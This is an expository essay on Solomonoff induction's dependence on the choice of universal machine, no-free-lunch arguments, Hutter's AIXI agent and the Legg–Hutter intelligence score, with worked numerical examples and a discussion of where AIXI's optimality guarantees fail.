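In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller shows how much can depend on the machine. He starts with an ordinary universal machine and a string s of a million coin tosses, which almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. He then defines a second machine that prints s when given the input 0. When the input begins with 1, it drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is universal because it can run any program for the first with one extra bit. But on this machine the complexity of s is 1 bit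 instead of about a million, and random input produces s with a probability of at least 1/2 instead of about 2^(−1,000,000). The invariance theorem allows this because its constant is about a million bits for translating programs from the second machine to the first.

The same trick can reverse a prediction from little data. Suppose we have seen ten zeros, and the only program that matters on the ordinary machine is a 3-bit one that prints zeros forever. The ordinary machine predicts another 0. A rigged machine prints ten zeros followed by endless ones when given the input 0, and it needs an extra 1 in front of every ordinary program. The two programs have weights of 1/2 and 1/16, so after ten zeros the rigged machine predicts a 1 with probability 8/9. If a 0 comes instead, the program that switches to ones is ruled out, and the two machines make the same predictions from then on. The total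 log loss over the eleven zeros is 4 bits on the rigged machine and 3 bits on the ordinary one. The regret bound holds despite the rigged machine's bad eleventh prediction.

This is a version of a riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He called an object "grue" if it is green and has already been observed, or blue and has not yet been observed. Every emerald observed so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) calls machines with a bias of this kind "gruesome". In Python, printing zeros forever takes less code than switching to ones after ten zeros, but only because of which operations are basic in Python.

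A machine can also be unhelpful without favouring any particular string. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if a machine has no programs of m bits or fewer, the limit on wrong predictions for a deterministic sequence does not rule out getting all of the first m predictions wrong.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, reply that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. They concede that for any short string and any continuation, some machine predicts that continuation, but they hold that predictions become independent of the machine as the string gets longer. They therefore suggest lengthening the string by putting prior knowledge, at the extreme all of science, before the data.

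This works if we fix the machine before collecting data, at least with probability 1 when the source is computable, but not if someone chooses the machine after learning how long the data are. Suppose they choose a machine that, given 0 followed by a program p, runs p as the ordinary machine would but reverses every output bit after position N, and given ten 1s followed by p, runs p normally. After N bits of any data, the reversed programs have 99.8% of the weight, so the next prediction is almost exactly the opposite of the ordinary one. The extra log loss is at most 10 bits in total, but it can come immediately after position N, and N could be the length of all recorded science. The rigged machine only needs to contain the number N, not any of that science. Hutter's standard for natural languages, interpreters of fewer than 100,000 bits, would not exclude this machine, because it and the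 ordinary machine can simulate each other with short programs.

### Müller's search for a natural machine

These machines are obviously contrived, but it is hard to measure how contrived a machine is without first choosing a language. Müller tried to derive that choice from the machines themselves. His second machine can simulate the ordinary one after reading a single 1, but the ordinary machine must read about a million bits to simulate the second. He therefore proposed that a machine is unnatural if other machines need long programs to simulate it.

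To make this precise, he defined a random walk from machine to machine. After a universal machine reads its first input bit, it behaves like some other machine, and for at least one value of that bit the other machine is also universal. The walk moves to a universal machine reached in this way, choosing by coin flip if both values lead to one. If the share of time the walk spends at each machine settled to a fixed value, those shares would measure how natural the machines are. The probability of a string, averaged over all machines with these shares as weights, would then not depend on any particular machine.

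Müller proved that the walk never settles into stable shares. He constructed an infinite series of universal machines, each of which leads to the next with a probability that approaches 1 so quickly that the walk may follow the series forever. He compares these machines to a computer virus, since each one simulates many slightly modified copies of itself. Some restricted sets of machines do give stable shares, but the result then depends on the choice of set instead of the choice of machine.

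Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. If a set of machines gives stable shares, so does the set made by renaming its outputs with a computable rule, such as one that swaps s with a string of a million zeros. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either set. Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will face this ambiguity. He has not proved this for every conceivable method, but any successful method would need a reason to prefer some names for things over others, which is the same problem as Goodman's riddle.

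### Neth's dilemma

Defenders usually answer the objection about machine dependence by appealing to convergence. The universal priors of any two machines dominate each other, so they give probability zero to the same events. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two probability measures with this property almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. Neth scales the priors into probability measures so that this theorem applies. Defenders usually answer the objection that the universal predictor is incomputable by saying that we can approximate it, for instance by stopping the search for programs after a fixed time.

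Neth argues that the second answer undermines the first. An approximation we can use has to be computable, and he assumes it is also a probability measure. Putnam's construction then gives a computable sequence on which the probability it gives the correct next symbol never rises above 1/2, so it gives the infinite sequence probability zero. A different approximation may give the same sequence a positive probability. The two then disagree about which events have probability zero, so the convergence theorem no longer applies. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart (2018) that in such a case at least one of the two approximations gives a positive probability to their disagreement approaching its maximum as they see the same data.

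He gives a simple example of two computable measures that never agree. One treats every bit as a fair coin flip, and the other assigns probability 1 to all bits being zero. On an endless sequence of zeros, the first always gives the next zero a probability of 1/2, while the second always gives it a probability of 1.

One could admit only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. But they would then all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, which is the kind of assumption Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid. A defender might instead say that their real probabilities are those of the universal prior, and that the approximation is only a tool for calculating them. Neth replies that a physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable prior. This is plausible, but he acknowledges that it depends on what it takes for an agent to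 have a prior, which he leaves open.

Because of the dilemma, convergence between universal priors is no reason to expect the approximations people build to agree, though they may still come to agree before long. Calling a method an approximation of Solomonoff induction is also of little use because, as Sterkenburg points out, any computable predictor would qualify, given a suitable universal machine and suitable limits on the search.

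### What is left of Occam's razor

If program length depends on the machine, so does the simplicity that Occam's razor recommends. The problem isn't limited to unusual machines, because every probability distribution corresponds to a code, and every prior therefore favours the hypotheses that are shortest in its own code. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that "simplicity" can describe any preference. A predictor on a gruesome machine follows Occam's razor as closely as one on an ordinary machine. The AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett likewise holds that simplicity is a property of descriptions, not of the things they describe.

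Sterkenburg's objection that the predictor's success comes from dominance, with simplicity adding nothing, applies even if everyone agrees on a machine. In his view, the practical advice that remains is to include as many hypotheses as possible in the prior, and he questions whether reaching it required so much mathematics.

A weak form of the razor holds for any choice of machine. The weights add up to at most 1, so no more than 1,000 hypotheses can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more. Since there are infinitely many programs, all but finitely many, including nearly all the long ones, must start with very small weights. But this is equally true of gruesome machines, and it doesn't determine which of two particular hypotheses deserves more weight. The theory therefore requires some bias of this general kind without justifying the specific preferences people have in mind when they appeal to Occam's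 razor.

### No-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner needs such a bias. Ebtekar and colleagues give a small example. An unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. We have seen that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and we want to predict its value at 0. There are 19^16 functions that fit the data, about 288 quintillion, and each possible value at 0 is given by exactly one in 19 of them. A Bayesian who starts with equal weights on all functions therefore learns nothing from the data about the value at 0.

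Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives 0. But x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, fits the same data and gives 9. The advice in statistical learning theory is to choose from a small class of functions, because a large class can fit almost any data. That doesn't settle the choice here, because there are 361 straight lines and also 361 cubics with the same x³ and x² terms as the second function. The definition of this class of cubics looks tailored to the data, but the size of the class is no reason to reject it.

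The same limit applies to predictors scored by log loss. No predictor's total log loss, averaged over all 2^n sequences of n bits, is below n bits, and only a predictor that assigns probability 1/2 to every bit achieves that average. A predictor whose loss is below n bits on some sequences must therefore have a loss above n bits on others.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that past experience cannot show which bias works, because the same counting argument applies to a series of learning problems. Even if someone knows the complete solution to every earlier problem, the series can continue in equally many ways to each possible next problem. They illustrate this with a model of evolution in which creatures survive only if they give the right answer for a new number each day. If every function is equally common in the initial population, the survivors of the first three days do no better than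 chance on the fourth.

Ebtekar and colleagues also discuss a more optimistic view from Micah Goldblum and co-authors, who argued in 2024 that real datasets and machine-learning models share a low-complexity structure, which lets a single class of models generalise across many domains. The theorems weight all functions equally, so they present no obstacle if some functions are more likely than others in the real world. Ebtekar and colleagues do not reject this view, but they ask what the complexity is relative to and why we should expect the structure to continue. These are fair questions about justification. But evidence can still support the empirical claim that current models and data share a bias towards low complexity, even if no evidence could justify induction itself.

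### Making the prior relative to what the learner has

For their own defence, Ebtekar and colleagues give up the search for an absolute measure of simplicity and use accessibility instead. They give the universal machine a second input, q, which contains all the information the learner can consult, such as the files on its computer and a copy of the web. Programs can read q, so a program is short if it can find most of what it needs there. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a command to download it is short for anyone with internet access. Ebtekar and colleagues call this context the learner's information vantage point. If q contains a Python interpreter, a program can use Python by giving the interpreter's address, which is much shorter than the interpreter.

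Write M^q for the universal predictor with access to q, and M^(p,q) for the one that can also read the code p of a rival. The central theorem states that on any data x,

regret of M^q against the rival ≤ log₂( M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x) ) + c.

The logarithm is the number of bits that reading the rival's code p would save in predicting x. It measures the information about x that p contains and q lacks. The proof uses dominance again, because a machine that can read p can also run it.

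This improves on the earlier bound, which was the length of the rival's description. Suppose a rival's code consists of a 500-bit method and a million random bits unrelated to the data. The earlier bound would allow it to win by about a million bits, but the new one allows only about 500 on average. A rival whose code contains next year's sports results could win by far more, but no one can write that code today. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that an r-bit program, even one supplied with random bits, cannot be expected to generate a rival with more than about r bits of new information about the data.

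The theorem shows that no rival can predict much better than M^q without information that the learner lacks. As Ebtekar and colleagues say, it does not show that M^q will predict well. The result answers machine dependence better than an appeal to the long run does, because it explains why a particular learner should use the languages and knowledge it already has. But the constant c still depends on the underlying machine, and 10 bits is enough to allow the machine that reverses its predictions after position N.

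The guarantee also does not carry over to predictors that we can run. M^q is incomputable, like M, and any computable substitute has a diagonal sequence. A rival predictor can predict this sequence perfectly using only the substitute's code and a short loop. If q includes the learner's own code, as it does in Ebtekar and colleagues' example of an AI program on a computer, that rival is easily accessible, and the substitute's regret against it is unbounded.

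## AIXI and the Legg–Hutter score: from predicting to acting

An agent's actions affect what it will see next, so it has to compare the futures that different actions would lead to. Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, builds such an agent by combining two existing theories. Decision theory describes how to plan when the probabilities of all outcomes are known. The agent does not know them, so it uses the probabilities given by Solomonoff's mixture instead.

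### Actions, observations and rewards

At each step, the agent chooses an action from a finite list, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a number called the reward. The agent tries to maximize its total reward. Its policy is the rule that gives its next action for every possible history of actions and percepts. For a chess program, the action is a move, the observation is the opponent's reply, and the reward might be 1 at the end of a won game and 0 at every other step.

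The agent's goal is specified only through the reward. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compare this to training a dog, where the trainer can't explain a trick but can reward the right behaviour. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is always to get more reward, but each environment has its own rule for giving reward, so the goal can amount to winning a game or solving a puzzle. The drawback, as in tests on animals, is that a poor result may only mean that the subject never worked out what the task was.

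Hutter has rich environments in mind, with percepts as large as video images and a lifetime of about four billion steps. Almost no percept would occur twice, so an agent that only recorded what had happened in each situation would hardly ever find a matching record. An agent therefore has to generalise, which AIXI does through its universal prior.

### The mixture over environments

An environment ν gives a probability to every series of percepts e₁…eₘ, given the agent's actions a₁…aₘ. The only structural condition is that a percept cannot depend on actions the agent takes later. The universal mixture has the same form as before, with the actions added as conditions:

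ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

In the equivalent form with programs, each program q takes the actions as input, outputs percepts, and has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)). The mixture assigns no probabilities to the actions, because the agent chooses them. After each percept, Bayes' rule updates the weights exactly as in Solomonoff induction.

### The formula

Suppose the agent has reached step k and cares about rewards up to step m, its horizon. AIXI's next action is

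aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{eₖ} max_{aₖ₊₁} Σ_{eₖ₊₁} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program q that prints the percepts e₁…eₘ when given the actions a₁…aₘ, so it is the mixture's probability for one complete history. The bracket adds up the rewards from now until the horizon. Each remaining Σ averages over the percepts that might follow an action, and each max picks the action with the highest average. The calculation starts at step m and works backwards, and the "arg max" at the front returns the best action rather than its value. Strictly, the averages should be divided by the probability of the history so far, but Hutter leaves this out because it is the same for every action and doesn't affect which is best.

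Even with only two actions and two percepts, planning 100 steps ahead involves 4^100 (about 10^60) possible histories. The sum over programs is also incomputable. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) therefore describes AIXI as a theory or formal definition more than an algorithm.

### An example with two environments and three steps

Suppose there are only two possible environments, and an agent goes left or right at each of three steps. In environment A, which has weight 1/4, left always gives a reward of 1 and right gives 0. In environment B, which has weight 1/16, left gives 0, while right gives 0 the first time and 3 each later time. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights become probabilities of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

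| Policy | Total in A | Total in B | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left; then left twice if that paid 1, right twice if it paid 0 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 | 3.0 |
| Right, left; then left if the second step paid 1, right if it paid 0 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 | 2.2 |
| Right, right; then left if the second step paid 0, right if it paid 3 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 | 2.0 |
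| Left three times, whatever happens | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 2.4 |

The agent starts with left because that is worth 3.0, while starting with right is worth at most 2.2. Starting with left also reveals which environment the agent is in, since the reward is 1 in A and 0 in B, whereas starting with right gives 0 in both.

This information has value because the formula alternates maxima and averages. If all the maxima came first, the agent would have to fix its three actions in advance, and its best plan would be to go left every time, for an expected total of 2.4. If all the averages came first, it would choose its actions already knowing the environment, and could expect 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.6. In the correct order, each action can depend on the percepts before it but not on those after it, and the value is 3.0. Being able to react to the first payment therefore adds 0.6, and knowing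 the environment from the start would add another 0.6.

In this example the agent gives up no reward to get the information, because left is also the action with the highest immediate reward. To see when an agent would give up reward for information, suppose that all the reward from going left arrives in one sum after the last step, too late for the agent to learn from it. Add a third action, look, which gives no reward but shows which environment the agent is in. With three steps, going left every time is worth 2.4 and looking first is worth 2.2, so the agent doesn't look. With four steps, the values are 3.2 and 3.6, so the agent uses its first step to look, although the formula has no term for curiosity or exploration.

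*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the common practice of giving an agent extra reward for novelty. Such an agent could collect that reward forever by watching a screen of random digits. The digits would not help to distinguish A from B, so AIXI would have no reason to watch them. However, how much AIXI explores depends on its prior, and with some priors it explores too little.

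### How far ahead to plan

The formula doesn't specify the horizon m, which Hutter calls the only significant arbitrary choice in AIXI. If the agent has a known lifetime, m can be its last step. Otherwise the usual solution is to multiply a reward k steps away by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as 0.42 if it is ten steps away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. Such an agent hardly plans beyond 20 steps, and any fixed horizon is too short for some tasks. Weighting the reward at step i by 1/i² instead makes the agent at step k look roughly another k steps ahead, so its horizon grows with its age. Hutter remarks that people also rarely plan further ahead than they have already lived.

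An infinite horizon can produce absurd behaviour, even though it looks like the neutral choice. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent that works for √l days in a row can then take l days of holiday. It gets no reward for working and a reward of 1 for each day of holiday. An agent with 110 days to live does best by working for 10 and resting for 100. The best time to stop working grows without limit as the lifetime does, so an agent with an infinite horizon works forever and gets no reward. An agent that knew the rule from the start would do the same, so the universal prior isn't the cause.

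### What the theorems guarantee

Hutter writes that he expects AIXI to be universally optimal, but his theorems prove less. The most basic guarantee, which follows from the definition, is that AIXI's expected reward, averaged over all environments weighted by its own prior, is at least as high as any other agent's. Another agent can still earn more in a particular environment. The third policy in the table earns 6 in B, twice as much as the policy with the best average earns there, but only 1 in A.

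AIXI is therefore Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every environment has a positive weight, so such a policy would have a higher average than AIXI, and none does. But this is a weak property, since the third policy is Pareto optimal too. To earn 6 in B, an agent must go right twice before it knows which environment it is in, and it can then earn at most 1 in A. Hutter regards Pareto optimality as necessary but not sufficient for an optimal agent.

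Solomonoff's convergence theorem also carries over, but Leike and Hutter point out that it applies only to the history that the agent's own actions produce. AIXI generally does not learn what would have followed from other actions.

No agent, including AIXI, can eventually do as well in every environment as an agent that knew the true environment all along. Hutter shows this with two environments. In the first, choosing 0 at the first step leads to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, and choosing 1 leads to "hell", where every later reward is 0. In the second, the two are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in must still choose, and either choice forfeits all later reward in one of the two.

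The long-run theorem is therefore conditional. A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if its average reward per step approaches the best possible average in whichever of those environments is the true one. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, the agent that plans with a Bayesian mixture over that class is too. The condition holds for slot machines with unknown odds, repeated games, and environments with a fixed set of states in which the agent can always return to an earlier state, so no mistake is permanent.

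This is a strong result, but it concerns long-run averages, which don't depend on how badly the agent does in the first million steps. It also requires a mixture over only the chosen class of environments, whereas AIXI's mixture covers every computable environment. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) therefore attributes the result to a variant of AIXI. Legg and Hutter go further than the theorem as Hutter states it when they write that AIXI itself converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers also conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally in every computable environment, but this turned out to be false for some choices of prior.

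The good error bounds for prediction also don't carry over to acting. Suppose a lock has about a million possible codes, each of which takes 20 bits to describe. Whatever order an agent tries them in, it can fail about a million times before it finds the correct one. Solomonoff's predictor makes at most 20 errors on a sequence with a 20-bit program, because each error removes at least half of the mixture's remaining weight, whereas a wrong code rules out only itself. Hutter concludes that no useful limit on an agent's errors can depend on the complexity of the environment alone. The situation improves if the agent's observations describe the environment, for instance if the code is written on the door, because then only the information still missing matters.

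Hutter also asked how well AIXI would do if its task were to predict a sequence, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess. Guesses don't affect the sequence, so there is no conflict between exploring and earning reward, and an agent that knew the source would just make the most probable guess each time. But for AIXI with a horizon of one step, he could only prove that the number of errors on a computable sequence is at most about 2^K, where K is the complexity of the sequence, while the bound for Solomonoff's predictor is proportional to K. The difficulty is that AIXI isn't told that its task is prediction, so it also considers environments in which failing with a 0 doesn't show whether a 1 would have succeeded. Hutter suspected that a much better bound holds, but he had no proof.

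### Seventy definitions of intelligence

AIXI is optimal in that it maximises expected reward, but calling it the most intelligent agent also requires arguing that this is what intelligence means. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered 71 definitions, of which 18 came from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual that interacts with an environment, it concerns success at some goal, and it involves adapting to different goals and environments. Their own informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, combines the three.

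The survey shows that the definition is mainstream, but not that experts agree on it. One of the 18 definitions from AI researchers is Legg and Hutter's own. Several psychologists do not mention goals. Lewis Terman, who adapted the first modern intelligence test for American children, defined intelligence as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", and Herbert Woodrow defined it as "the capacity to acquire capacity". Legg and Hutter reply that their definition implicitly includes abilities such as reasoning and learning, because an agent without them would fail in many environments. This is reasonable, but it makes these abilities valuable only as means to reward. Two AI researchers on the list, Ray Kurzweil and Pei Wang, include working with limited resources in their definitions. Legg and Hutter's definition leaves this out, so needing a billion years of computation for each move does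 not lower an agent's score.

### The Legg–Hutter score

The formal version gives each policy π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum covers all computable environments μ whose total reward can never exceed 1, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. The sum corresponds to the "wide range of environments" in the informal definition, and V to the ability to achieve goals.

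Legg and Hutter restrict the sum to computable environments for two reasons. Most uncomputable environments have no finite description, so nobody could use them in a test, and they have little structure that an agent could learn. A computable environment may still behave randomly, because only its probabilities have to be computable.

Legg and Hutter limit the total reward an environment can give instead of discounting future rewards. With neither, the expected total could be infinite, and a discount would give a different definition of intelligence for every value of γ. Under the limit, each environment determines how much early rewards count relative to late ones. For example, one of their environments gives a reward of 2^(−k) at step k if the agent's action differs from its previous one, so agents that learn quickly receive more.

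The score covers infinitely many environments and cannot weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they regard using Occam's razor as part of intelligence. They imagine a game in which a stranger points to one $10 note after another and hands each over if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes, but this time the stranger shoots the player. A less intelligent player who said no would have survived, but only by luck. On this view, intelligence means choosing what is most likely to succeed given what one knows, so the score has to reward such choices on average, even if they sometimes lead to disaster.

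The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. An environment that produces intricate observations and gives the maximum reward for every action is complex, but no agent can fail in it.

We can calculate the scores of some simple agents if A and B from the earlier example are the only environments. Dividing all the rewards by 6 keeps the totals from exceeding 1.

| Agent | Total in A before dividing | Total in B before dividing | Score |
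|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with the mixture | 3 | 3 | 0.156 |
| Always left | 3 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Random | 1.5 | 1.875 | 0.082 |
| Always right | 0 | 6 | 0.063 |
| Planner that minimises reward | 0 | 3 | 0.031 |

The agent that always goes right is unbeatable in B but scores lower than the random agent, because B has only a quarter of A's weight. Legg and Hutter make the same point about Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer. Deep Blue can only play chess, which has little weight because it is a fairly complex environment. They rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation. Learners that remember more steps or plan further ahead rank higher still. Their arguments for this ranking are informal, and they say they don't know how a human would score.

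One drawback of the weighting is that simple environments dominate the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine the score almost completely, even though almost all environments are more complex. Legg and Hutter say that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. The formula implies only the first of these claims. Because the weights have a finite sum, the environments above some level of complexity have a negligible total weight, and an agent could fail in all of them and still score close to the maximum.

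AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. The score adds up an agent's expected rewards in all environments, each multiplied by the environment's weight, and AIXI maximises this sum, provided that the score and AIXI use the same environments, machine and rule for rewards. Hutter first ranked agents by the reward they could expect under AIXI's prior, and he and Legg later turned this ranking into a number. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence of its intelligence, and shows that AIXI is intelligent only if the score is a good definition of intelligence.

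### Prediction, goals and planning

If we accept the definition, it suggests that prediction is only part of intelligence. In AIXI's formula, the predictor is just the innermost sum. The rewards in brackets specify the goal, and the alternating maxima and averages do the planning. Either can change while the predictions stay the same. The last agent in the table above has the same beliefs about A and B as the first and plans just as carefully, but it aims for the lowest reward, and its score is a fifth of the first agent's.

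Planning can make as large a difference. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where an agent at the bottom can either rest or climb. Resting at step k earns 2^(−k−4). Climbing earns nothing, but the agent then slides down at the next step, and sliding at step k earns 2^(−k). Suppose two agents know these rules perfectly. One considers only the next reward, so it always rests and earns 1/16 in total. The other looks two steps ahead, climbs every time, and earns 1/3. Better prediction would not help the first agent, because it already predicts without error.

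Better prediction therefore raises an agent's score only when it leads to better actions. The score depends only on behaviour, so it does not require an agent to contain a separate predictor. Genewein and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2026 which found that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. The division between predicting and planning is thus partly a design choice, though the agent's goal must still come from outside the predictor.

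### AIXI as the upper end of a scale

Genewein and 13 co-authors, most of them at Google DeepMind and including Legg and Hutter, use AIXI to discuss how far AI might develop. *From AGI to ASI* places three kinds of system on a continuum. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly as capable as a median human at most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. In the paper's example, an ASI given a year or less would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on the same problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. AIXI, which the paper calls universal AI, is at the upper end. No system can reach it, but a series of increasingly powerful ones could approach it.

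The paper uses the Legg–Hutter score to argue that intelligence comes in degrees, that there is room above the human level, and that we can therefore discuss the path from AGI to ASI without an exact threshold for either, but it doesn't measure anything with the score. It also warns that comparing AIXI directly with a trained language model is misleading. AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts without data, so its counterpart is a language model's design together with its training procedure. To compare AIXI with a trained model, one would first have to give it the same training data. Even then, a specialised system could do better on a particular set of tests, and AIXI would be sure to do better only as the tests became broad enough.

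Genewein and colleagues also treat AIXI as a recipe for training a predictor on as wide a range of data as possible and then adding explicit search and planning. They think this resembles current practice, in which developers train a large language model and then build an agent around it. They take the resemblance as some support for the idea that current methods could lead to ASI, but they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. They also acknowledge that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

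The scale's weakness is that it uses different measures at its two ends. The paper defines AGI and ASI by tasks that matter to humans, but AIXI is at the top only for average performance over all computable environments, with the simplest weighted most heavily. A system could become far better at medicine or engineering with almost no change in its Legg–Hutter score. Genewein and colleagues mention the objection that this average may not be the relevant measure for AI systems in our world, and they consider limiting it to tasks of present and future human interest. They note that a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees.

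## Where AIXI's guarantees fail

The guarantees for Solomonoff induction do not carry over to AIXI, mainly because the data an agent sees depend on its own actions. A predictor that wrongly expects a coin to land tails nearly every time still sees the heads, so its errors shrink. But an agent that wrongly believes opening a certain door leads to disaster leaves it shut, and never gets the data that would correct the belief. Two other problems come from AIXI's definition, which places it outside the environment it reasons about and gives it the sole goal of maximizing a numerical reward that arrives with its percepts.

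### A belief that the agent never tests

Leike and Hutter prove that an unlucky prior can tie AIXI to almost any computable policy, however poor. In their setting rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is a weighted average of its future rewards, so values also lie between 0 and 1. Take a policy π, such as doing nothing, and a small number ε. Let ν be an environment that produces percepts with the same probabilities as the universal mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. Now let the agent plan with the mixture

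ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

This is also a universal mixture, because ξ gives every computable environment some positive weight. ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything that happens while the agent follows π, so their weights stay in the ratio 1 to ε. With ε = 0.01, ν keeps 100/101 of the total weight. Departing from π is then worth at most 1/101, even if ξ predicts the highest possible reward for it. The agent therefore follows π as long as ξ gives π a value above 0.01. Leike and Hutter call this mixture a dogmatic prior.

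Replacing ξ with ξ′ would barely affect prediction. The new mixture gives every sequence at least 0.005 times the probability that ξ gives it, so its total log loss is at most about 7.6 bits higher. But the same replacement can make an agent lose almost all the reward it could have earned throughout its lifetime. Requiring short interpreters between machines doesn't prevent this. The machine behind ξ′ needs only about 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, and the ordinary machine can simulate it with a program that consists mainly of a description of π and ε.

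Suppose the task is to predict a binary sequence for a reward of 1 per correct guess, and π gets every third guess right. With the dogmatic prior for π, AIXI earns an average of 1/3 per step, while tossing a coin would earn 1/2. An agent that cares only about the next reward doesn't get stuck this way, because when π's guess is almost sure to fail, it has nothing to lose by trying the other symbol. When choosing among slot machines, AIXI can get stuck on any machine that pays something.

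A second construction works for an agent with two actions and a known lifetime of m steps. The machine reads the first m bits of each program as a key, and swaps the agent's action at step k whenever the k-th bit of the key is 1. Since the key is random, the agent's actions don't affect the probabilities of its percepts, so every policy is optimal. This machine is easier to reject as unnatural, because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and the construction fails if the agent lives longer than m steps.

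The two constructions show that AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem, so any guarantee for it needs some assumption about the machine or the environments. For example, it is enough that the agent's horizon keeps growing and that the mixture is limited to environments with a fixed set of states and no permanent mistakes, which excludes ν. The constructions do not show that AIXI would behave badly on a machine based on an ordinary programming language.

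### What remains of AIXI's optimality

AIXI is Pareto optimal on every machine, but Leike and Hutter show that every other policy is too in the class of all computable environments. Suppose a policy π were not Pareto optimal. Then some policy σ would do at least as well as π in every environment and better in one, so the two must choose different actions after some history that both can reach. Consider an environment that replays this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as π would and 0 forever if it doesn't. Here π earns more than σ, which contradicts the assumption. This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only needs to store one finite history and one action. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing.

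The Legg–Hutter score distinguishes between agents, but their ranking depends on the choice of universal machine. Take the first action that AIXI chooses on an ordinary machine, and consider an environment that gives reward 0 forever after that action and 1 forever after any other. Some universal mixture gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. Under that mixture, AIXI and any other agent that always starts with the same action score at most 0.001, while any agent that always starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Dogmatic priors can also give poor policies high scores. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, we can choose a universal mixture that brings its score as close to the maximum as we like.

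Even on an ordinary machine, an agent can score well without planning. If the score discounts rewards with γ = 0.95, the rewards after step 90 carry less than 1% of the total weight. A table listing AIXI's action for every history of up to 90 steps would therefore score within 0.01 of AIXI. The table is finite, so a computer could follow it, although nobody could build it.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence because which agent is best depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. People who agree on a machine can still use the Legg-Hutter intelligence score to compare agents, but the ranking partly reflects their choice.

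### How much exploration is enough

A standard that doesn't depend on the prior has to compare the agent with the best policy in the true environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two such standards. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its value approaches the best possible value in every environment of a class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall, averaged over time, tends to zero. A weakly optimal agent may explore forever, but only for a shrinking share of its time. According to Lattimore and Hutter, Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture about AIXI's optimality in 2010 by proving that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior meets the weak standard in all computable environments. His key idea was that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

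Other agents cannot meet the strong standard either, at least if they choose their actions deterministically and their discounting is computable. Suppose that going up always pays 1/2 and going down pays 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop going down for long stretches, since each stretch would lower its value. Let T be a step after which it never does so again. A second environment is identical until T, but from then on a long enough run of downs unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent sees the same percepts in both environments, so it never finds the larger reward.

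Deterministic computable agents fail even the weak standard. An environment can run the agent's own code and give a reward of 1 for any action except the one the agent is about to take. This is Putnam's diagonal argument applied to actions instead of predictions.

Lattimore and Hutter also prove that no policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal when the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)). With these weights, as with the 1/i² weights, the agent's horizon grows with its age. Finding a hidden reward may require exploring for as long as the agent has lived so far, and an agent that keeps doing this spends a fixed share of its life exploring.

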